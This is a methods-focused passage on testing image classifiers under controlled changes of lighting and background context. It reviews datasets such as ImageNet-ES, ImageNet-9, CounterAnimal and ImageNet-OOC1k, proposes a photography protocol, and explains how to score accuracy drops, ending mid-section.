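Photographs taken at night have real noise, shadows and street lamps. Loh and Chan's ExDark (2019), short for Exclusively Dark, contains 7,363 low-light photographs of 12 kinds of objects, including bicycles, cars and cups. However, the objects and places differ from those in daytime collections. If accuracy is 15 points lower on ExDark than on daytime photographs, the cause may be the darkness, the objects, the surroundings or the photographers' habits. People also tend to delete pictures in which they can't make anything out, so ExDark may leave out the worst conditions.

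ExDark is useful for checking whether a result from controlled pairs holds outside the laboratory, but it can't be used to measure the accuracy drop caused by lighting alone.

### Adding up photographs taken under single lamps

For controlled pairs of real photographs, the tester has to light the same object in several ways. This takes fewer photographs than one might expect, because light adds. Light from one lamp does not alter the light from another, and a surface sends back the same share of each. As long as the camera and the scene stay fixed, the image under two lamps is the sum of the images under each lamp alone:

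I(left + right) = I(left) + I(right)

A tester can photograph the mug once under each of eight lamps, then compute how it would look under any of the 255 combinations, or with some lamps dimmed. Film studios use the same principle in the Light Stage, a rig that uses thousands of lamps to record an actor's face under light from many directions.

The sum works only if the pixel values are linear, or proportional to the light that reached the sensor. Suppose a spot on the mug reads 0.50 under the right lamp and 0.02 under the left lamp, which leaves it in shadow. Under both lamps it reads 0.52. A tone curve with exponent 1/2.2 turns 0.52 into about 0.74 in the finished file. It turns the separate readings into 0.73 and 0.17, which add up to 0.90 and make the spot much too bright. The tester should add the raw readings first and then apply the curve.

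Jin and colleagues used this principle to make a dataset for robots. They hung light-blocking curtains around a robot arm, installed eight colored LED bulbs, and had the robot repeat the same recorded movements while the color, direction or intensity of the light changed. They then computed 196,000 synthetic recordings from 2,800 real ones by mixing raw frames in steps of 1 percent. The mixtures closely matched real frames taken under the combined light, while averages of finished PNG files did not. Robots trained on the synthetic recordings succeeded in 13, 16 and 5 of 20 trials on three tasks, compared with 14, 19 and 7 for robots trained under the real light. The synthetic results were slightly worse on every task, but with only 20 trials each, the differences could be due to chance.

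Their light-meter readings show that light from separate lamps adds roughly as expected, but a bulb's red and blue settings do not add up to its purple setting. The left lamp alone gave 73 lux and the right lamp 76, and together they gave 144, close to the expected 149. Red light gave 172 lux and blue light 72, but purple light, which mixes the two, gave only 95, far below their sum of 244. The likely reason is that each bulb dims its red and blue when it has to produce both. A tester who wants to compare a computed mixture with a real one should measure the real one first.

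Stray light causes another error because it appears in every photograph, so a sum of eight photographs contains it eight times. The tester can remove it by taking one photograph with all lamps off and subtracting it from each of the others. Dimming a lamp by computation, like dimming a finished file, produces images with unrealistically little noise unless the tester adds some. A highlight that clips in one photograph will be wrong in every sum that includes that photograph.

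### ImageNet photographed again under set lights

To make ImageNet-ES, a dataset introduced in 2024, Baek and colleagues put a large television in a small dark room with two ceiling lamps and a Canon camera on a fixed mount. They displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and photographed each with the lamps on and with the lamps off.

Half of the pictures form the test set. For each of these pictures under each light, the camera took 27 shots with manual settings, one for every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). It took five more with automatic exposure, because the automatic settings may vary from shot to shot. That makes 64,000 test photographs. The other half of the pictures, shot with 64 manual settings, brings the total to 202,000.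 Three people reviewed the shots of each picture for consistency.

A television is a strange object to use in a lighting test because it produces its own light. Switching off the ceiling lamps removes the room light that the screen reflects, but it does not darken a mug shown on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that their setup may miss how light interacts with real three-dimensional objects.

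Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the television with prints. ImageNet-ES Diverse uses the same 1,000 test pictures, each printed on an A4 plastic sheet and fixed to a board 28 centimeters from the camera. Two lamps, one on the left and one on the right, were set to different levels to give six light settings. The researchers left out a seventh, with both lamps off, because the photographs came out black. With the same 27 manual and 5 automatic shots of each print under each light setting, the dataset has 192,000 photographs. A print reflects the lamps' light as a real surface does, but it is flat, so the shadow under a printed mug doesn't move when the lamps change. The researchers describe the lighting by the lamps' control levels, from 0 to 255, rather than in lux, which makes it harder to reproduce.

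The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, from the 2025 paper. The ResNet and EfficientNet models are convolutional networks, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer. OpenCLIP is an open version of the image-text model CLIP, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. DeepAugment and AugMix are methods of training on heavily edited images.

| Model | Original files | Monitor, auto-exposure | Monitor, average of 27 settings | Prints, auto-exposure | Prints, average of 27 settings |
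|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.8 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-T | 90.6 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 26.5 | 16.9 |
| SwinV2-S | 91.7 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.9 |
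| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 94.3 | 66.1 | 71.3 | 38.8 | 24.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-b | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 44.5 | 28.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

The models are within 9 points of each other on the original files but 45 points apart on the auto-exposed prints. The largest DINOv2 model does best on every set of photographs. The second ResNet-50 does much better than the first, but the researchers also list a larger training set for it, so the heavy edits may not be the cause. The result therefore may not contradict the finding that heavy edits do not help with real photographs.

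### How much of the drop comes from the light

Most of the drop in the table has causes other than lighting. The original files never went through a screen, a printer or this camera, so the drop also includes the effects of all three.

In the 2024 paper, ResNet-50's accuracy was 86.3 percent on the image files, 80.1 percent on photographs of the monitor taken with the single best manual setting, and 32.2 percent on those taken with auto-exposure. Photographing the screen therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 6 points, and auto-exposure lowered it by roughly another 48. Switching off the lamps, with auto-exposure on, lowered it by only 4.4 points.

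*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on photographs of prints under each of six lights. With auto-exposure, accuracy ranges from 34.9 to 39.4 percent, a spread of less than 5 points, compared with 87.6 percent on the original files. Attributing the whole drop of about 50 points to changes in lighting would overstate their effect about tenfold. The reference condition in a lighting test should therefore be a photograph taken with the same camera and setup that differs from the test images only in lighting.

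Auto-exposure compensates for part of a change in light before the classifier receives the image, so the small spread does not prove that CLIP tolerates such changes. With the exposure fixed, Baek and colleagues found much larger effects for images shown on the monitor. At the most sensitive of the 27 settings, switching the lamps changed accuracy by 11.7 to 18.2 points, depending on the model.

The way the camera compensates for a change in light also affects the image. Suppose the lamp over the mug dims from 500 lux to 50. If the shutter stays open ten times as long, the sensor collects as much light as before, and the two photographs should be nearly identical. If the camera raises the ISO tenfold instead, the picture is equally bright but about three times as noisy. If it opens the aperture from f/16 to f/5, it collects about ten times the light but blurs more of the background. Auto-exposure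 may mix all three, so two photographs meant to differ only in light can also differ in noise and blur.

To separate these effects, the tester can photograph the scene under each light in three ways. With all camera settings fixed, pictures taken under two lights show the full effect of changing the light, including any loss of brightness. If the tester instead adjusts the shutter time until a gray card is equally bright in both pictures, the remaining differences come mostly from color, direction and shadows. With auto-exposure, the pictures show what an ordinary user of the camera would get. If the classifier fails only with fixed settings, better exposure control may be enough to fix the problem. If it also fails with matched exposure, something other than brightness is causing the failure.

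### Choosing camera settings to suit the model

Because exposure had a large effect, Baek and colleagues developed Lens, a method they describe in the 2025 paper. Lens takes several photographs of the scene with different camera settings, runs the classifier on all of them, and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence. It needs no labels or retraining. Compared with auto-exposure, Lens raised the 12 models' average accuracy from 59.8 to 85.6 percent on the monitor and from 34.2 to 59.8 percent on the prints.

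A fixed setting can do as well as Lens if it suits the scene. On the monitor, the best manual setting gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of 80.1 percent, against 78.6 percent with Lens. But no single setting suited both the monitor and the prints. The one with the best average over all models and both datasets came close to Lens on the prints, with 58.3 percent, but reached only 73.4 percent on the monitor. The researchers could pick these settings only because they knew the correct labels. Short shutter times suit a bright screen but leave a print too dark, which also limits how fast Lens can work. Taking all 27 shots takes 2.41 seconds, while the 18 quickest take 0.16. With those 18, the small network ResNet-18 kept almost all of its accuracy on the monitor (73.7 percent against 73.8) but fell from 34.6 to 25.1 percent on the prints.

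The photographs that Lens selects are sometimes so dark or so bright that people struggle to make out the object. Baek and colleagues show that, for three of the six lights, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 64 to 67 percent of such photographs but 20 to 49 percent of those that looked better to people. When a panel relabeling the test images answers "can't tell", the picture may therefore still contain enough information for a classifier, so the tester should record such cases separately rather than discard them.

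Lens is a remedy for sensitivity to lighting, and leaving it on during a test can spoil the results. When it picks a different setting for each light, the two photographs in a pair no longer differ only in lighting. It also selects the highest of up to 27 confidence scores, so the confidence it reports will tend to be too high, and a classifier that was calibrated on single photographs may no longer be calibrated.

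Im and colleagues try to avoid this overconfidence. Their method compares CLIP's early-layer activations on each photograph with its typical activations on ImageNet pictures and keeps the five photographs that match best. It makes 64 cropped or mirrored versions of each, keeps the 3 percent with the most confident predictions, and takes a vote. With a version of CLIP whose prompts had been trained further, this reached 87.9 percent on the monitor and 67.3 percent on the prints, about 3 points more than the same model with Lens. They also tried digitally changing the brightness and color of the auto-exposed photographs, but this did not help on average and often hurt, which again suggests that edits cannot replace information the camera did not record.

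Im and colleagues call CLIP a vision-language model, but it cannot answer questions in sentences. Neither they nor Baek and colleagues tested a current multimodal model that can, so this line of work has no controlled lighting results for such models, and inferring them from CLIP would be risky. The same photographs could be used to test these models. The tester would have to ask the same question about every picture and repeat it several times for each, since these models can give different answers to the same input.

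### A small protocol

A tester with a spare room, two adjustable lamps and a camera that saves raw files can run a useful test in a few days. The following plan uses 50 real objects, five from each of ten classes, and needs 1,650 photographs.

1. **Objects.** Include matte, glossy, dark and pale examples in each class. Put each object on the same gray table, mark its position, and do not touch it until all its photographs are finished. Change the lights around the object, because putting an object back in exactly the same place is difficult.

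2. **Lights.** Block the windows. Use four conditions: a reference of 500 lux at 4,000 K from both lamps, the same light dimmed to 50 lux, 500 lux at 2,700 K, and 500 lux at 4,000 K from the left lamp alone. Each of the last three differs from the reference in one respect, so a failure points to intensity, color or direction.

3. **Readings.** Measure lux and color temperature at the object's position before each session. Jin and colleagues average their lux readings over four directions and repeat each measurement three times, which is easy to copy. Write down the lamp model as well, because two lamps with the same color temperature can have different spectra. Photograph a gray card under every light.

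4. **Exposure.** Fix the focus, aperture, ISO and white balance under the reference light, and choose a shutter time at which no important part of the object clips. Photograph each object under every light with these settings. Then repeat the three changed lights with the shutter time adjusted until the gray card matches its reference brightness. Finally, photograph all four lights with automatic exposure and automatic white balance. That gives 11 combinations for each object.

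5. **Repeat shots.** Take three photographs of every combination, and pause for a few seconds after each change of light. If the label changes in 2 percent of repeat pairs under identical light, a change in 3 percent of pairs under new light is hardly a finding.

6. **Return to the reference.** Before removing an object, switch back to the reference light and check the gray card and the object's position through the camera. If the card's brightness has drifted or the object has moved, discard that object's series and take it again.

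## Making test images that differ only in context

Context is harder than lighting to change on its own. A tester can dim the lamp over a mug without changing anything else in the room. To show the same mug on a lawn, the tester has to either carry it outdoors, which also changes the lighting, or cut it out of one photograph and paste it into another, which leaves traces that may affect the classifier's output. Most context tests have one of these problems, and the better ones include a way to measure it.

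### Four ways to change the context

The simplest change is to remove the background. The tester marks the mug's pixels with an outline called a mask and replaces everything else with black, white or gray. If the classifier still labels this object-only image "mug", the mug's pixels were enough. If it doesn't, it may have relied on the kitchen, or its training images may not have included a mug on a plain background. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't show how a misleading background would affect the classifier.

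The tester can instead make a background-only image by covering the mug with a black box or by inpainting, in which software fills the gap with plausible counter and wall. If the classifier still answers "mug" more often than chance, the surroundings carry information about the label and the classifier has learned some of it. This doesn't show that the classifier relies on the surroundings when the mug is visible. A person might also guess "mug" from a gap beside a coffee machine, but would change their mind if they saw a bowl there. Another option is to keep the mug and remove other objects. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2019) introduced a method that edits selected objects out of a photograph and measures how a model's output changes, so a tester could remove the kettle and leave the rest of the kitchen.

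Swapping the background places an object, such as a mug, on a lawn or a beach. This comes closest to measuring how much the surroundings affect the classifier's answer when the object is visible, but the drop in accuracy also includes any errors caused by cutting and pasting the object.

The last option is to collect photographs of the object in unusual places. These photographs have real shadows and no pasted edges, but they don't form controlled pairs with ordinary photographs of the object. A mug photographed on a beach, for example, is usually a different mug from the one in the ordinary photograph, and the distance and light differ too.

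### What cutting and pasting adds

A pasted mug can look wrong in four ways. If the mask is slightly too large, the cutout includes a rim of the kitchen background, and if it is too small, the handle may be missing. The scale may be wrong, with the mug as tall as a tree, and shrinking the cutout also removes detail. The position may be odd, with the mug above the grass or in a corner of the frame. The lighting may not match either. For example, a warm bulb lit the mug from the left, but the sun lights the lawn from above, and the mug casts no shadow on the grass.

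To fix this, the tester first does the same cutting and pasting without the change under test. The tester cuts out the mug, inpaints the gap, and pastes the mug back into its own kitchen at the size and position it will have on the lawn. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the edges, the inpainting, the scale and the position. Next, the tester pastes the mug into a kitchen from another mug photograph. The light and perspective no longer match, but a kitchen is still a likely place for a mug. Finally, the tester pastes the mug onto the lawn.

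Suppose a classifier recognizes 95 percent of mugs in the original photographs, 90 percent when they are cut out, moved and pasted back into their own kitchens, 86 percent when they are pasted into other kitchens, and 74 percent when they are pasted onto lawns. Cutting, moving and pasting lowers accuracy by 5 points, the mismatch between mug and background by another 4, and the misleading scene by another 12. A tester who compared only the original photographs with the lawn images would wrongly attribute the whole 21-point drop to the misleading scene.

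ImageNet-9 made the same-class control well known. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made eight versions of each picture. One is the original, and one shows the object alone on black. Three hide the object behind a black box, a patch tiled from the surrounding background, or a black silhouette. The other three paste the object onto a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class on the list.

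A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labeled 96.2 percent of the original images, 82.3 percent of objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3 percent of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 6-point gap between the last two figures to the background's class. The other 14 points of the drop came from pasting and from losing the original scene, so comparing random backgrounds with the originals would have more than tripled the apparent effect. The gap was 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points across five networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference by the number of training images or by how finely the classes were divided.

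Their most striking figures need more caution. They report that one network needed the background to classify 35 percent of the pictures, meaning that it classified the original correctly but got it wrong when the object was on a random background. That count doesn't take the same-class control into account, so some of these errors must come from the pasting itself. They also found that for 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class. This is a worst-case result from trying many backgrounds on each object, so it is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary background.

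The same-class control has a weakness too, because pictures from one class tend to have similar lighting. People photograph most fish near water and most instruments indoors, so a fish pasted into another fish picture may match the light better than one pasted into a concert hall. Some of the remaining gap would then come from lighting. A tester can reduce this effect by choosing, for each object, same-class and different-class scenes with similar brightness and color.

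Background-only images can leak information about the missing object. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects without backgrounds, then tested it on backgrounds without objects. It scored about 23 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing, presumably because the size of the filled-in box where the object had been correlated with the class. They also avoided learned inpainting, since a program trained on photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

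### Size matters more than position

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) used the own-scene control while varying the object's size and position. They cut out each ImageNet object, inpainted the hole, and pasted the object into its own scene or a random one, in the center or the top right corner. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, which scored 76.1% on the unaltered photographs.

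| Object's share of the picture | Own scene, center | Own scene, corner | Random scene, center | Random scene, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Shrinking the object lowered accuracy by 27 points even in its own scene, while moving it to the corner never lowered it by more than about 6. The accuracy gap between the object's own scene and a random one grew from 19 points for the largest objects to 30 for the smallest. Two benchmarks can therefore show very different background effects for the same network just because one uses smaller objects. Most ImageNet objects are near the center and fill about half of the picture, so even the largest size in the table is smaller than a typical ImageNet object.

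An object's position may affect one network's accuracy but not another's. A second ResNet-50, trained with more heavily edited pictures, did better on ordinary photographs (80.3 percent), but when the largest objects were placed in random scenes, its accuracy fell from 45.1 percent with the object in the center to 36.4 percent with it in the corner.

Fatima and colleagues cut out the rectangular box around each object because automatic masks were sometimes poor. Each pasted object therefore keeps a little of its old background, which may help the classifier in a random scene, and has a visible rectangular edge, which may hurt the classifier. They did not paste objects into other scenes of the same class, so the 19 to 30 points include the effects of mismatched light and perspective.

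Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids part of the problem by pasting every bird onto a background of either land or water. The classifier has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, most birds appear on the matching background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for OpenAI's CLIP, which was not trained on Waterbirds. CLIP recognized 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water but 70.1 percent on land, and 99.1 percent of landbirds on land but 90.5 percent on water. For both kinds of bird, it answered "waterbird" more often on water than on land. Rough edges are unlikely to explain these differences, since the birds are pasted in both conditions.

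### Photographs from unusual places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested classifiers on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. Each camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, so a network can easily learn the background along with the animal. The classifiers did worse at sites that had supplied no training pictures. The change in background may not explain the whole drop, because light, distance and camera angle also differ between sites.

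To build ObjectNet (2019), Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects at home, in assigned rooms, angles and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. These photos break the usual link between object and place without pasting objects into new backgrounds. They also vary the object's pose, so a low score on ObjectNet is hard to attribute to context alone.

The CounterAnimal dataset groups photographs of the same kind of animal by background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* because researchers had usually chosen earlier test images to expose weaknesses in ImageNet-trained networks, and CLIP may not share those weaknesses. A spurious feature is one that accompanies a label in the training data but is unreliable in use, such as snow for polar bears. For each animal, the dataset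 has a common group, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter group, such as polar bears on grass. One version of CLIP recognized 97.6 percent of the bears on snow and 70.9 percent of those on grass.

The change in background may explain only a small part of that drop. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that the two groups also differ in pose, viewpoint and scale. Their method sorts the patches of a picture into clusters of similar content, blocks one cluster at a time, and measures how much the match between picture and label weakens. They called an error background-driven if the clusters that mattered most lay outside the animal. CLIP mislabeled 32.1 percent of the common group and 46.6 percent of the counter group, but the background-driven share was nearly the same, at 6.23 and 7.26 percent. If these are shares of the errors, background-driven mistakes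 rose from about 2.0 to 3.4 percent of all pictures, which explains less than a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. About 60 percent of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

A separate test supports the objection, at least for some models. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compared ordinary classification with a method that masks out the background and classifies only the object. For two large CLIP models, the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points with both methods, so the background cannot be their only cause.

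Neither result completely rules out an effect of the background. A jaguar can look so much like a cheetah that open grassland decides the classifier's answer, and the patches that mattered most could still all lie on the animal. Agarwal and colleagues would count that as a confusion between similar animals. They also point out that the images were split into groups using CLIP's own accuracy, so part of CLIP's drop may reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the groups. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from CounterAnimal that ImageNet-trained networks depend less on context than CLIP does.

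Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, in which an image-editing model redraws 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes against each of 20 backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy on these 33,000 images was on average 23.8 points lower than on the originals. It hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. As with generative relighting, the editing itself may cause some of the drop. Testing CLIP on pictures redrawn against their original backgrounds would show how much.

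A tester who has the room and lamps from the lighting protocol can avoid both pasting and uncontrolled photographs. The tester keeps the mug's position, the lamps and the camera settings fixed, and changes the large printed backdrop behind the mug (a kitchen, a lawn or a street) and the object beside it (a kettle or a garden trowel). A print of grass still reflects some green light onto the mug, so the tester should hold a gray card at the mug's position for each backdrop and move the print further back if the card changes color.

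### ImageNet-OOC1k: mismatch by degrees

The tests described so far compare fitting surroundings with unfitting ones, but some surroundings are more unfitting than others. A mug is less out of place on a garden table than on a coral reef. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tests classifiers across these degrees of mismatch. Its benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, starts from hand-checked masks for ImageNet validation pictures. The researchers removed the object from each picture with an inpainting program, repeated the process when the result looked wrong, and kept 1,137 empty scenes. They also used the masks to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. Any object can go into any scene, which allows about 14 million pairings.

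To decide how badly an object fits a scene, they used the last layer of trained classifiers. That layer has one list of numbers, or weights, for each class. The classifier multiplies the weights by its internal representation of the picture to get that class's score. Classes that depend on similar visual features have weights that point in similar directions. With u(i) for the weights of class i, the distance between two classes is

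D(i, j) = 1 − [u(i) · u(j)] / [|u(i)| |u(j)|]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If "mug" had weights (1, 0), "cup" (0.8, 0.6) and "lighthouse" (0, 1), the distance from "mug" would be 0.2 to "cup" and 1 to "lighthouse". Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries.

Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten classifiers. They standardized each classifier's distances by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, averaged the distances across classifiers, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For each scene, they ranked all classes by their distance from the class of the object originally in it. For a forest scene that originally contained a small bird, other birds have low ranks and a television has a high one.

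They tested 35 existing models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and one version of CLIP. Before swapping anything, they measured objects and scenes separately. Accuracy on objects against plain black, white or noise backgrounds was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The drop was similar for all three backgrounds, though cutting out the objects may account for some of it.

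With the object removed, six representative models still identified it correctly in 13.3 percent of the scenes on average, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object, almost nine times as many as in a shuffled comparison. Inpainting can leave hints of the object, as Xiao and colleagues feared, so people inspected these scenes, though they would catch a leftover paw more reliably than a faint texture.

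For the main test, the researchers made 953,862 composites from 260 of the scenes. They chose each object's size, position and small changes in brightness, color and angle at random, without regard to its rank. All 35 models were less accurate at the 25 farthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, by 9 to 19 points and by 14.5 on average.

### Why accuracy rises in some scenes

The steady decline is an average over scenes. When Bersch and colleagues analyzed the 260 scenes one by one, accuracy tended to rise with distance in 76 of them, and strongly in 25. Scenes with a strong decline were mostly natural, such as forests and seas. Accuracy rose more often in places that people had built or furnished.

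They suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs there, while a room or a street can hold almost anything, but they say the reason remains unclear. Another possible reason is that the benchmark ranks objects by their distance from the missing object, not from the place. If someone photographed a dog in a kitchen, the benchmark treats the empty kitchen as a dog scene. It then ranks a wolf as a close fit and a mug as a distant one, although the mug belongs in a kitchen. Such cases would be more common indoors, where many unrelated objects share a room.

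### Checking the composites and the distance scale

Size and position were random, so they should not vary with distance, but chance or the shapes of the cutouts could still produce a pattern. The researchers checked 18 properties, including object size, position, outline and rotation, and none had a correlation above 0.027 with rank. The area of the box around the object had the largest estimated contribution, about 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

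They then fitted regressions that gave every scene and every cutout its own baseline, so that an especially hard cutout could not distort the trend. The average decline shrank by about a third, from 14.5 to 9.9 points, once the comparison allowed for how easy each cutout is to recognize. On a separate sample of 30,000 composites, differences in brightness and color across the pasted edge explained almost nothing further. These checks are thorough, but they cannot distinguish a scene that suggests the wrong object from one that merely matches the object badly in light or perspective. Pasting objects back into their own scenes would not distinguish these cases either, but it would show how much pasting alone reduces accuracy.

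Another concern is that the test could be circular. The distance scale comes from the weights of ten classifiers, eight of which are also among the 35 models under test, so the results could reflect patterns that were built into the scale from those same models.

If that were the whole explanation, the eight contributing models should decline much more than the others. They lost 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for six related models and 13.3 for 21 models from unrelated families. The researchers also compared each contributor's decline on a scale made from its own weights with its decline on scales made from the others' weights. For seven of the eight, the difference averaged only 0.3 points. The exception, ResNet-101, lost 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the others, but the other 34 models also declined steeply on its scale, by an average of 20.5 points.

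As a further check, they made scales from three networks that were trained without labels and not used to make the original scale. They added a final layer to each network, trained that layer to distinguish the ImageNet classes, and computed distances from the layer's weights. Accuracy fell again, by 12.0 points on the combined scale.

Other kinds of distance gave different results. When the researchers ranked classes by how alike their pictures looked to one of these networks, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it started. For most models, accuracy also didn't decline steadily with distances based on the meanings of class names or on the number of steps between them in the word hierarchy WordNet. The circularity worry is therefore only partly answered, because the result doesn't depend on reusing the same models but does depend on a scale that comes from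 learning to tell ImageNet classes apart. The title's term "semantic distance" suggests meaning in general, which the evidence doesn't support. No one has compared the scale with people's judgments of what belongs where.

### Evidence that the final answer loses

A wrong answer on a composite might mean that the network never detected the object, or that it detected the object but based its label on the background. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that collects information from 196 image patches into one list of numbers and computes the label from that list. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the label computation to each patch separately to show which class scores highest for that patch at a given stage of the network.

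In 14.1 percent of 75,000 composites, at least 20 patches favored the correct class but the network's final answer was wrong. These cases made up about a third of its errors. In them, the correct class usually ranked close to the top, most often second, and an average of about 54 patches favored it. That compares with 142 in the clearest successes and 3 or 4 when the network detected almost nothing.

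The pasted objects covered only about a tenth of the picture, or some 20 patches, so these patches include some that show only background. The evidence had therefore already spread beyond the object, and the failure seems to be that it stopped spreading too soon.

To check whether the lost answers were recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the top label with the runner-up. It does so when the two scores are close, the two classes are far apart on the distance scale, and the patches favoring the runner-up form the tighter cluster. The rule recovered 4,277 of the lost answers and made 456 correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers had tuned the rule on the same images. Without retuning, the rule raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

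As the mismatch grew, most of the additional errors occurred on images where few patches favored the object, so lost evidence is also not the main reason accuracy falls with distance.

### Models that answer questions

The effect of context differs between vision-language models. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested two open models, LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, on 2,392 objects in photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and coasts. Each model chose the object's name from eight options, once with the full photograph and once with everything except the object masked in gray.

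LLaVA was right 62 percent of the time with the full scene and 71 percent without it. InternVL's accuracy instead fell from 91 percent with the scene to 76 percent without it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the background interferes with LLaVA's performance and helps InternVL's.

The answer options complicate this, because one was the correct object and each of the other seven was typical of a different kind of scene. A model that recognizes a kitchen can thus pick "stove" by ruling out options like the bed and the bathtub, without identifying the stove. Masking the scene removes that shortcut, but it also removes every other object in the photograph, which may help a model that would otherwise name the wrong one. Wrong options that belong in the same room as the correct object would show whether the scene helps InternVL recognize the object itself. Two models are also too few for a general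 conclusion, and one of them, LLaVA 1.5, is now old.

A model can still infer context when the background is masked. Shown only the object, LLaVA named the right scene 59 percent of the time and InternVL 53 percent, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

### Training on the context on purpose

All these tests take a finished model and try to infer what it learned from its training pictures. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) controlled the training pictures as well. They rendered six sets of German traffic signs with the same 82 classes and the same number of images. In three sets, each sign appears where the traffic code makes it most likely, so a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings are random. Within each group of three,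 the camera faces the signs squarely in one set, at moderately varied angles in another and at widely varied angles in the third.

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rendering system that produced the images and compared it with real photographs of signs. The researchers trained three kinds of network on each set. Comparing a network trained on matching surroundings with one trained on random surroundings isolates the effect of the association between sign and surroundings, which is nearly impossible with photographs from real roads.

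They were mainly interested in heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an answer. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that the weight a heat map gives to the background can reflect the training data and the task, as well as how well the network has learned. A network may, for example, need the pixels just outside a sign to tell a triangle from a circle, or to judge how far the camera angle has distorted it. Bright patches outside the sign are therefore weaker evidence of a bad shortcut than engineers often assume. The same caution applies to the maps that Agarwal and colleagues used to sort CLIP's errors.

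The rendering system also prevents mismatched light, because a panoramic photograph supplies both the background and the light that falls on the sign. But this means that lighting can differ between types of background. Of the 70 town panoramas, 13 show night scenes, compared with 4 of the 70 country ones. In the sets with matching surroundings, a dark image is therefore more likely to show a town sign, and a network could score better by using the light without learning anything about buildings or trees. Using the same numbers of day and night panoramas for town and country would remove that clue.

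## Scoring the answers

The tester has to summarize a classifier's labels for the test photographs in a few scores. Two common scores can rank the same two classifiers in opposite order, so the tester should choose the score when writing the requirement, before any results come in.

In a hypothetical test with controlled pairs, a tester photographs 1,000 objects under a lamp at 500 lux (light A) and again with the same lamp dimmed to 50 lux (light B).

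| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong under A | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

### Accuracy drop and relative drop

accuracy drop = accuracy under A − accuracy under B = 80 − 74 = 6 percentage points

relative drop = accuracy drop / accuracy under A = 6 / 80 = 7.5 percent

Someone who wants to know how many more mistakes to expect in the dimmer light should use the accuracy drop. The relative drop, which is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, helps when comparing classifiers that start at different levels. A third measure is the rise in errors, here from 200 to 260, or 30 percent. A seller could truthfully quote the relative drop of 7.5 percent and a competitor the 30 percent rise in errors for the same test, so a report should always include the accuracy both before and after the change in light.

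### How many objects change

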